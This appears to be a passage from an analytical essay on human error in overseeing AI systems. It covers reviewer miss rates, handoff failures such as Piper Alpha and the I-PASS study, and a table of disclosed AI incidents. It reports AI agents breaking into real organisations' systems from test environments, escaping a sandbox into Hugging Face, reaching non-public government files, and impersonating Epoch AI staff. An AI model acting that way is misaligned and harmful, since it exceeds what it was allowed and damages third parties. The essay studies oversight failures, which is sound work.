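The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit could explain this decline, and so could the rarity of dangerous commands, since each safe request makes danger seem less likely. But Anthropic does not say whether the testers who had seen many requests resembled those who had seen few. People who click quickly would reach their fiftieth request sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later results.

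These testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support a product decision. A comparison from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them might explain some of the gap.

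The true miss rate for working developers could be much lower than 86% and still be a problem. The 86% figure may not apply to slower, more deliberate reviews. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its earlier post said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

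### Checking an agent's code

People also miss errors when they have time to investigate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explaining the problem. In the rest, it had a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not reveal. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

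The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, a miss rate of 61%. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got, which shows where the 43 unsuccessful reviews failed:

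| Where the review failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. Being more suspicious would have helped these people only if it had led them to run a different test. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write its own tests. This can work, but the check isn't independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

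Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their review had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failed reviews, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

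After the first three tasks, participants learned how they had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. About 91% of them made some extra check both before and after this feedback, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks, not more frequent ones. Practice may explain part of it.

A visible failure may also have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

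Two-thirds of the tasks began with a defect, so rarity does not explain the high miss rate here. People might miss even more in ordinary work, where defects are presumably less common. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. Participants fixed 75% of the planted defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the result also depends on which defects the researchers planted.

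### Faulty problems in a screened test set

More reviewers and expertise do not guarantee a clean result. SWE-bench is a set of real software problems used to measure how well AI models can program. A model proposes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used widely when reporting on new models.

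OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they found. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct fixes that did not match a particular implementation. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

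The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. That selection favors flawed problems, because a model will struggle with a problem whose test rejects correct answers. But even if every other problem is sound, the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500.

Independent misses at a low rate could not have produced this result. If each expert had independently missed one flaw in ten, and OpenAI had removed a problem when any of the three objected, only one flawed problem in a thousand would have survived. The original pool would have had to contain 82,000 flawed problems for this many to remain. Even if removal had required two objections, the pool would have had to contain about 2,900, well above the 1,699 problems that the experts reviewed.

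The experts probably missed some of the same flaws because those flaws were hard to see. A reviewer who knows the original fix may think it natural that the test requires a particular function name. Exposing the assumption takes another correct solution, and strong models later produced many. The auditors may also have used a stricter threshold than the original reviewers, in which case some of the 82 were flaws the reviewers had noticed and tolerated. OpenAI does not report enough to calculate the original reviewers' miss rate.

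### Assumed reviewer accuracy

Plans for overseeing AI sometimes assume a level of human accuracy that nobody has measured. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way for companies to decide how much human review an AI agent needs. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated how confident it was, and the method sent the less confident answers to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

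reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer success

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, rather than having clinicians review them. They acknowledge that this assumption capped the reliability of every arrangement they tested at 90%.

They also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still meet a target of 76% reliability, with a statistical safety margin. Fifteen of the 16 systems met the target when reviewers were assumed to succeed 90% of the time, although one did so only by sending every case to a person. The lowest workable success rate ranges from 66% for GPT-5.5 to 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. If reviewers succeeded only 75% of the time, five systems would meet the target.

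The low success rates in the coding experiments do not show that clinicians would fall below 75% on medical records. But reviewers would receive the cases the AI system was least confident about, and if people also find those cases hard, they may do worse than on an average case. Chatrath and colleagues' general method allows for this, but the fixed 90% does not. A company that wants to rely on such a calculation could test reviewers on a sample of cases with known answers.

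### Twice the output with flat revert rates

Although reviewers miss many errors, there is evidence that a company can greatly increase its output of AI-written code without more faults reaching its products. The best of it comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes merged per engineer.

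Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates at which developers reverted or fixed changes after merging stayed flat.

Bodkin and colleagues found that review also thinned in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

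The revert rate may have stayed flat because automated reviewers catch as many faults as people did, or because AI-written code contains fewer faults. Human reviews may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so losing them made little difference. The findings come from one company that was enthusiastic about AI and gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains in output as closer to an upper limit than an average.

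If the revert rate stays flat while output doubles, developers revert about twice as many changes. More importantly, they revert only the changes whose faults they notice. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault and that developers later notice 60% of these. They revert six changes and miss four. If the number of faulty changes rises to 15 and developers, who now read less of the code, notice only 40% of them, they still revert six but miss nine.

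Revert rates are most useful for faults that break something soon after release. They reveal little about a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or a change that weakens a safety monitor without obvious effects. They would also reveal little about the errors that exposed chains of thought at Anthropic, because those errors did not disrupt training.

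## What is lost when work changes hands

A reviewer can miss an error because someone else had the fact that would have exposed it. Such facts can get lost when work changes hands, even if both sides do their own part well. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had been taking hacking tests on machines with a live internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the tests had known the machines were connected.

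### Missing information, misunderstandings and unowned duties

Suppose an engineer finishes her shift while a training run is in progress, and the program that monitors the run has broken. The handoff to her colleague could fail in three ways:

- **Missing information.** She doesn't mention the monitor, so he assumes that it works.
- **Misunderstanding.** She writes "monitor off", meaning that it has failed and needs fixing. He thinks she switched it off on purpose.
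- **Unowned duty.** They both know it has failed, and each expects the other to fix it.

These describe what went wrong between two people, while slips, lapses and mistakes describe what went wrong in one person's action. The engineer who doesn't mention the monitor may have forgotten to (a lapse) or wrongly judged that it didn't matter (a mistake).

These problems need different fixes. A longer handoff note may supply missing information, but it also gives the reader more to misread and doesn't settle who should fix the monitor. To catch a misunderstanding, the receiver has to say what they think they were told, and a duty that nobody owns has to be assigned to a named person.

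Outsiders find these failures even harder to classify than slips, because identifying a misunderstanding requires knowing what two people believed, and those people may work for different companies with different lawyers.

### The shift change on Piper Alpha

Explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990.

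The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. During the day, staff had shut down one, pump A, for maintenance. As a separate job, contractors had removed its safety valve for testing. They could not refit the valve before the evening, so they covered the opening with a metal plate.

Shortly before 10 p.m., the other pump stopped and the night shift could not restart it. They knew pump A was out of service for maintenance, but that work had barely begun and they did not know about the valve, so bringing pump A back seemed reasonable. Cullen concluded that when they started to do so, condensate leaked around the plate, which was not tight enough to hold the pressure, and ignited.

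The missing valve was recorded in the platform's permits to work, the forms that authorise a job and show what state the equipment is in. But the two jobs on pump A had separate permits that did not refer to each other, and staff kept the permits for suspended jobs in a different office from the control room. The outgoing shift did not mention the valve at handover. Contractors were supposed to return a permit in person and discuss the job, but many routinely left the form on a desk.

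The night shift lacked information that existed in writing a short walk away. They had no reason to look for a second permit, because the one they knew about seemed to explain why the pump was off. The same thing could easily happen at an AI company, where an engineer who finds a note explaining why a safeguard is off may not look for a second note giving another reason.

Several of the people who could have explained what happened died that night, so Cullen had to reconstruct parts from indirect evidence. The handoff does not account for all the deaths, because the platform's fire pumps were not set to start automatically and two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into the shared pipeline after the first explosion. As at Knight Capital, a small omission did enormous harm partly because of existing weaknesses.

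### Air traffic controllers relieving one another

An air traffic controller handing over a dozen aircraft has to keep directing them while a colleague learns where they are and what they are about to do. Controllers call this understanding "the picture", and some of it doesn't appear on any screen. For example, the outgoing controller may have promised a neighbouring sector that one aircraft will stay below a certain height.

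Safety researchers in the United States and Europe have reported that air traffic controllers make many of their errors in the first minutes after taking over a position. To tell whether the error rate is higher in those minutes, we need to know how much of the controllers' working time they make up, which may be a lot if stints are short. Suppose controllers work for 90 minutes at a time and make a third of their errors in the first 15. Those 15 minutes are a sixth of the time, so the error rate is 2.5 times as high as in the remaining 75. If controllers made a sixth of their errors in the first 15 minutes, the two rates would be equal. Handovers may also coincide with changes in traffic, which could themselves raise the error rate.

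The US Federal Aviation Administration prescribes a procedure for these reliefs. The incoming controller first watches the position and reads the displays. The outgoing controller then gives a spoken briefing from a checklist, and the incoming one asks questions. Next, the incoming controller states that they have taken responsibility. Finally, the outgoing controller looks over the position once more and may stay to watch for a while.

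Each part of the procedure guards against a different loss. The checklist makes the outgoing controller less likely to leave something out. Questions expose misunderstandings, particularly when the incoming controller has already looked at the traffic and can notice if the briefing doesn't match it. The statement marks when responsibility passes, so there is no period when each controller thinks the other is in charge.

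The procedure also makes both controllers responsible for a complete and accurate briefing. Durso, Crutchfield and Harvey (2007), in *The Cooperative Shift Change*, similarly treat the relief as a joint task. The outgoing controller knows the traffic but may be too used to an oddity to mention it, and the incoming controller, who is new to the traffic, is better placed to ask about it.

Many handoffs in AI development lack this overlap. An engineer in London may leave a written note for a colleague in San Francisco who starts work hours later, and a contractor may send a finished test environment to a customer who never speaks to the person who configured it. In both cases, the receiver can't easily ask questions, and nobody watches them start the work.

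### The I-PASS study in nine hospitals

The best-known evidence that better handoffs reduce harm comes from children's hospitals. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied trainee doctors at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The doctors handed patients over to one another at each change of shift, and the researchers taught them a fixed structure called I-PASS:

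- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened and what the plan is.
- **Action list:** what needs doing, by when, and by whom.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor repeats the main points back and asks questions.

The last item addresses misunderstandings, and the action list addresses unowned duties. The other three are mainly there to supply information.

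The researchers measured errors for six months before the programme and six months after it, at the same time of year. Nurses trained for the study searched patients' records and incident reports for possible errors. Doctors who did not know which period each case came from then judged whether it was an error and whether it had caused harm. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
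|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Unpreventable injuries from care | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient, and the doctors included more of the information the researchers were looking for.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Other improvements at the hospitals at the same time, such as new software or better staffing, could have produced some of the fall. The nurses who collected the cases presumably knew whether the programme had started and may have searched a little less hard afterwards. But unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which is some evidence against both explanations. If patients had been less ill, or the nurses less thorough, unpreventable injuries would probably have fallen too.

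Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme combined the five-part structure with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

If the programme did cause the whole fall, about a quarter of all medical errors on these wards depended on how doctors handed over patients. Handoffs were then an important source of errors, but the error rate per handoff was not necessarily high. If doctors handed over each child six times during an average stay, the programme prevented 5.7 errors per 600 handoffs, or about one in a hundred, and most handoffs would have done no harm even before the training.

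Later results point the same way but are weaker in some respects. Starmer and colleagues followed the programme in 32 hospitals, including wards for adults (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Harmful events related to handoffs fell by 47%, but doctors reported these events themselves, and their recent training may have changed how they reported. Parent and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial of a similar programme in intensive care units, with each unit starting at a randomly chosen time. Doctors were less often unprepared after a standardised handoff, but patients' length of stay did not clearly change.

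### Anthropic, Irregular and the internet connection

Irregular is an Israeli security company that tests how well AI models can hack, so that developers know the risks before release. It provided Anthropic with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

Irregular built the environments and named the fictional companies the models would attack. Anthropic was responsible for the prompt, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet, and models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic at first attributed this mainly to the faulty set-up, but later concluded that the models had also been reckless and too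 ready to believe that everything was simulated.

#### What each company believed

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, but also reports that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. These statements are hard to reconcile. If both companies thought the machines were isolated, they shared the same mistaken belief. A misunderstanding would normally mean that they believed different things, for example that Irregular's engineers thought the test called for internet access while Anthropic thought it did not.

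Such a mix-up would have been easy to make. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company varies the parameters between sets of simulations, and some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so a setting that is right for one test can be wrong for the next. But Irregular describes the access in these tests as unintentional, which suggests that its engineers meant to block it.

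In November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure at his company, Bloomberg reported. He said the "isolation guards" had not been set up as intended for the specific tests. He also used the word "misunderstanding" and called the fix very straightforward. Bloomberg noted that he had so far disclosed few technical details.

His account fits several explanations. An engineer at Irregular may have known the right setting and failed to apply it, which would be a slip or lapse within one company, not a handoff failure. Someone may have misread what Anthropic wanted, or nobody may have written the requirement down. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, so some of these had presumably been left unsaid or unwritten. The published accounts do not establish why the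 connection was open, so the cause is best left unclassified.

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least several thousand simulations on several models. In Williams's HEART method, time pressure can make an error up to 11 times more likely. But neither company has said which step was rushed, and a three-day deadline can't explain why nobody noticed the connection for months.

#### The checks that could have caught it

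Anthropic says that either company could have validated every route to the internet before the tests began, monitored the logs while the tests ran, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. A prompt that stated which systems were off limits might also have helped. According to Irregular, the instructions in one of the tests gave the addresses where the model should find its target. But Anthropic reports that nothing in the prompts restricted where the models could search.

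Irregular had one relevant check of its own, which failed. Its engineers normally make sure that no real company or website has the same name as a company they invent, but this time they missed a little-known domain. A better name check would have removed one real target, though the machines would still have been online.

Some of these checks are more promising than others. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs in total, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 16,000 for an even chance. The odds of noticing a problem might have been better than this, because some other runs may have contained signs of internet access without an attack.

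The problem would also have been hard to recognise. Irregular points out that logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. A monitor tuned to detect attacks would have flagged most of what the models were supposed to do. Irregular also notes that the incidents usually began late in a run, after hundreds of turns.

An engineer could have checked the connection before the run, without any of this searching, by trying to open an outside website from inside each type of test machine. If the connection was open from the start, this check would have revealed it whether or not the model later used it. An unwanted connection gives no visible sign while a test is running, as with many of the easily missed steps described earlier, so someone has to look for it.

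Neither company has said whose job that was. Anthropic wrote in its prompt that there was no internet access, apparently without confirming it, and may have relied on Irregular, which built the environment. Irregular may have expected a customer with its own security team to check anything that mattered to it. If so, neither company had taken responsibility for the missing test, whatever caused the wrong setting. This reading is plausible, but it is a guess about what the two companies expected, and Anthropic's statement that both could have checked does not show that each was counting on the other.

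#### The search and the batch it missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, starting on Thursday, 23 July. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By Friday it had identified the three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday, it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though at first it could not reach one of them. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

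Anthropic notified the people affected three days after finding the incidents. Detecting them took much longer, about three months for the earliest.

In September, Anthropic explained that it had used AI agents in its first search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The 141,006 runs were those in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a batch of runs on machines that also turned out to have internet access, and that batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

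The open connections therefore began at least six months before Anthropic discovered them. Anthropic has not said whether one wrong setting persisted or somebody repeated the error.

Staff found the missing batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. A handoff can expose an error like this because anyone handing over a complete set of records has to establish what the complete set is, and may then find a gap that the people using the records every day have never had a reason to notice.

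Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is more convincing than the first because it did not depend on staff knowing which machines were online, and staff had been wrong about that. It still relied on an AI model to judge the flagged transcripts. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is too few to establish how many others it might have missed.

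#### One contractor, several customers

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google, like Anthropic, disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular says all of these disclosures involve the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The accounts may differ because Irregular's post concentrates on the test with the unlucky company name, which several customers ran.

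When one contractor tests models for several companies, an error in its set-up can affect them all. An operator's change to a shared file spread in the same way at the internet services described earlier. The companies' checks may also fail together if each company assumes the test environment is sound because its competitors already use it. None of the companies seems to have found the connection before Anthropic's search in July.

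METR's investigation may clarify who believed what. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks from September and can be extended. METR published a report on Anthropic in early November, but that report concerns the pace of AI research and is separate from the investigation into the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. For now, the explanation of the misunderstanding comes from the two companies involved. One of them has since set requirements for its outside testers.

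### OpenAI's May observation and the Medicare portal

Information can also get lost inside one company. According to OpenAI, an observation its staff made in May 2026 did not reach the people who handled the July incident. Whatever the reason, this counts as missing information because the people handling the incident needed it.

It is harder to judge how much difference the observation would have made. Staff who watch AI agents at work see many odd things and can't report them all to everybody. If they did, people would miss the useful reports, much as doctors stop reading drug alerts that are usually wrong. An observation that looks like an obvious warning in July may have looked like one more curiosity in May, when nobody knew which team would need it. In a shift change, by contrast, the sender knows who the receiver is.

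Organisations outside the company may wait longer to learn of an incident. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that an OpenAI model gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal, on 18 June 2026 and reached both public and non-public files. Officials said the portal holds statistics on Medicare and medicines but no individual medical information, and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September.

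Australia's government went twelve weeks without knowing that someone had read its non-public files. That delay includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to tell Australia. If OpenAI discovered the access in early September, its monitoring was slow and its handoff was fast, but if staff knew in June, the handoff took nearly three months. Mint does not report the date of the discovery, so the case can't be classified.

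A company may also withhold information deliberately, and while it does, outsiders can't tell this from a failed handoff. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites. According to Reuters, OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until the news agency made it public. A better handoff form would not have changed that decision.

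### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, learned about another company's test while it was happening. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI models for misbehaviour, told AI agents to find the official answers to problems that did not exist, and never to give up. The problems were supposedly part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and the agents looked for the answers on Epoch's real website.

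Both organisations published reports in November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the organisation's site and impersonated its staff. It states that the agents accessed no private data.

TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news article about the two reports, gives the clearest sequence of events. About 40 agents began probing the site on 20 October. Epoch's staff noticed and set up a decoy address and a channel for the agents to write to them. In three hours, the staff received 487 messages and the decoy received 36,411 requests. Trajectory read its agents' transcripts, discovered what they had done, and told Epoch the next morning.

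Epoch could see the agents but had no explanation for them. Trajectory has acknowledged that it ran experiments without consent. A message from Trajectory before the test would have given Epoch the chance to refuse and told its staff what the traffic was and whom to call. This is another case of missing information, but Epoch was not expecting any and so could not have asked for it.

After Epoch was told, the two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents found the real one and connected to it directly. The agreement was clear enough, but the technical barrier meant to enforce it failed. From 26 October, Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents reached its real systems again, but this time Epoch had agreed to the risk.

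Trajectory's report also describes a handoff within the firm. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the two reports, mentions only in passing a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. The obvious suspicion is that nobody took over supervising the experiment. Colleagues may each have thought that somebody else was doing it, or nobody may have realised how much supervision the manager had been doing. But if the firm did name a replacement who did not know what to watch for, the failure was missing information instead.

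Absences of this kind probably deserve more attention than they get. A manager may fall ill without warning and be unable to brief anyone, and much of what a manager does may not be written down. An organisation can practise shift changes because they happen every day at a known time. Handoffs caused by sudden absence are rarer, but each may be much more likely to fail.

Neely points out that no regulator required either report, and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. He also thinks that knowing the other would publish influenced each of them. If he is right, the two reports together are better evidence than a single company's account, since neither organisation could safely leave out something the other knew. Epoch may not have known about the manager's leave, so Trajectory deserves some credit for including it.

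### Classifying the cases

| Case | Type of failure | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha's missing valve | Missing information | Exactly what the contractors told the control room |
| Internet access in Irregular's tests | Unclassified | What each company thought the setting should be, and whose job it was to test it |
| OpenAI's observation in May 2026 | Missing information | Whether anyone could have recognised its importance at the time |
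| Access to the Medicare portal | Unclassified | When OpenAI discovered it |
| Trajectory's first test on Epoch's website | Missing information | Why Trajectory did not ask first |
| The manager's leave at Trajectory | Unclassified | Whether someone had agreed to take over |

Missing information is the only type that can be identified in the table with any confidence, but it is also the easiest to establish afterwards, because an investigator can check whether a message exists. Showing that someone misunderstood a message requires that person's honest account of what they thought it meant, and an unowned duty may leave no trace except a task that nobody did. If all three unclassified cases turned out to be unowned duties, that type would be as common in the table as missing information.

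## Whether disclosed AI incidents show the same clustering

The argument's third premise is that failures at AI companies cluster at routine, frequent steps, as some failures in hospitals and internet services do. The AI incidents described so far seem to fit this pattern, since many began with a setting, a software package or an edited instruction. But companies chose to disclose most of these incidents, and larger studies of AI incidents rarely record which human step went wrong.

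### Eighteen disclosed incidents

The table covers the AI incidents described above and one described below, OpenAI's release of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. It includes only incidents that happened at an AI developer or a firm that tests AI models, and that a published account traced at least partly to something a person did, decided or failed to do. It excludes errors that researchers planted in experiments.

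| Incident | Step | Kind of error | Review | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two exposures of chains of thought | Setting up training | Slip, lapse or mistake | Automatic checks, perhaps not for this error | Anthropic found them but has not said how |
| OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning | Setting up training | Slip, lapse or mistake | Not stated | A scan of past training runs |
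| Claude Opus 4's exposed reasoning | Setting up training | Unclear priorities, closest to a mistake | Not stated | Anthropic's own reports |
| Internet access in Irregular's tests | Setting up tests | Unclassified | No known check of the connection | A search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted |
| Anthropic's unpublished files | Publishing | Slip, lapse or mistake | Not stated | The files were publicly visible |
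| Claude Code's source | Publishing | Slip, lapse or mistake | Not stated | Outside developers copied it |
| Grok, February 2025 | Changing live instructions | Mistake, probably also rule-breaking | Skipped, if xAI required one | Users found the instruction |
| Grok, May 2025 | Changing live instructions | Rule-breaking | Bypassed | Users saw the replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Changing live instructions | Slip, lapse or mistake | Not stated | Users saw the posts |
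| Anthropic's takedown request | Responding to a leak | Slip or mistake | Not stated | It affected outsiders |
| Delay in stopping an OpenAI agent | Responding to an alert | Unclassified | Began three minutes after the alert | An automatic monitor |
| Anthropic's incomplete search for incidents | Investigating | Mistake | Not stated | Staff were assembling records for METR |
| Valid flags dismissed at Anthropic | Reviewing | Probably mistakes | The review itself failed | Anthropic found them but has not said how |
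| Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified | Reviewing | Probably mistakes | Three experts per problem | A later audit |
| OpenAI's observation in May 2026 | Handoff | Missing information | Not stated | OpenAI's account of the July incident |
| Trajectory's first test on Epoch's website | Handoff | Missing information | Not stated | Epoch's staff noticed the traffic |
| A manager's leave at Trajectory | Handoff | Unclassified | Not stated | Trajectory's own report |
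| The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Approving a release | Mistake | Several, including expert testers | User feedback and internal monitoring |

Nine of the 18 incidents arose while people were setting up training or tests, publishing something, or changing a live product's instructions. This appears to match the clustering that the premise predicts, but in three of the nine, someone made a deliberate choice or the company had not settled its priorities. The other six may have been slips or lapses, though no published account establishes that any of them was.

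The mix of steps also depends on how the cases were collected. Most were chosen because they illustrate set-up errors, missed reviews or failed handoffs, so all three would appear often even if they were a small part of what goes wrong. The selection rule leaves out failures with no known human error, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In that case, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. The table therefore can't show what share of AI failures people cause. It can't show how well reviews work either, because errors that reviewers catch in time rarely become incidents.

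Even the count of nine is debatable. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. Counting Anthropic's two exposures separately would give ten of 19. Treating Grok's three incidents as a single failure to control its instructions would give seven of 16.

The number of opportunities for error matters more, as in the earlier worked example. If staff at these companies performed the set-up, publishing and editing steps 10,000 times and approved 20 releases, the error rate would be 0.09% for the routine steps and 5% for the releases. Companies may also disclose some errors more readily than others. If they disclosed half of their errors at the routine steps but only one in 20 of their bad release decisions, the true totals for the cases in the table would be 18 and 20. No company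 seems to have published how many opportunities for error it had or what share of its errors it discloses, so these cases can't establish error rates or even rank the steps.

Anthropic's freeze on its training environments produced something closer to a rate, since the company flagged more than one in ten of those in use. But the faults ranged from scoring rules that a model could cheat to wrong settings, and Anthropic has not said how many there were of each. Even careful staff could produce a rate of one in ten, which is about the chance that the 40-setting configuration file in the earlier example contained an error.

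### Incidents at AI cloud services

Microsoft's internal records avoid part of the disclosure problem because its engineers log incidents whether or not they become public. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used records from June 2020 to February 2024. To study causes, they selected high-severity incidents that had a detailed analysis and labeled each with the cause that seemed most prominent.

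| Root cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out chips | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% |
| Operation errors | 12.7% |

The configuration category includes wrong settings, which caused 13.1% of all incidents, typically through human error. In one case, engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed. Operation errors include using expired credentials or outdated software components. Wrong settings and operation errors together account for about 26% of incidents, so routine human errors were a large minority of the causes. The remaining configuration problems are more varied, and some arose when a surge in traffic exceeded a fixed limit that may have been reasonable when chosen.

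Chen and colleagues withheld the number of incidents, as company policy required, and did not report how many changes staff made. But they did report how often staff reassigned incidents to another team, which is close to an error rate for assigning incidents to teams. Staff reassigned 14.3% of the incidents that people reported and 9.3% of those that automatic monitors detected. Some of these reassignments were not errors, because solving a problem can take more than one team.

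A later Microsoft study shows how much the choice of categories matters. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. They attributed 60% to the software that runs the models, 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to "operational failures".

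Wrong settings, which suggest operator error, appear in three of the four categories. Misconfigured deployment templates caused about eight of the infrastructure failures, and a misconfigured alert caused one operational failure. All 25 model configuration failures involved missing or wrong settings, or invalid output that resulted from them. Together, these make up about 34 incidents, or 22%.

The true share could be higher. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues classified it by the one mentioned first in its summary. If an engineer set a limit badly and requests then timed out, the engineer's error would not be counted if the summary mentioned the timeouts first. But a wrong setting is not necessarily a slip, and an automatic tool may have produced it.

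In both studies, routine set-up and operating errors therefore account for roughly a quarter of severe incidents, less than hardware and software faults combined. Oppenheimer and colleagues found stronger clustering at two of their three internet services. Both AI studies come from the same company and concern running models for customers, so they provide little evidence about training, safety tests or release decisions.

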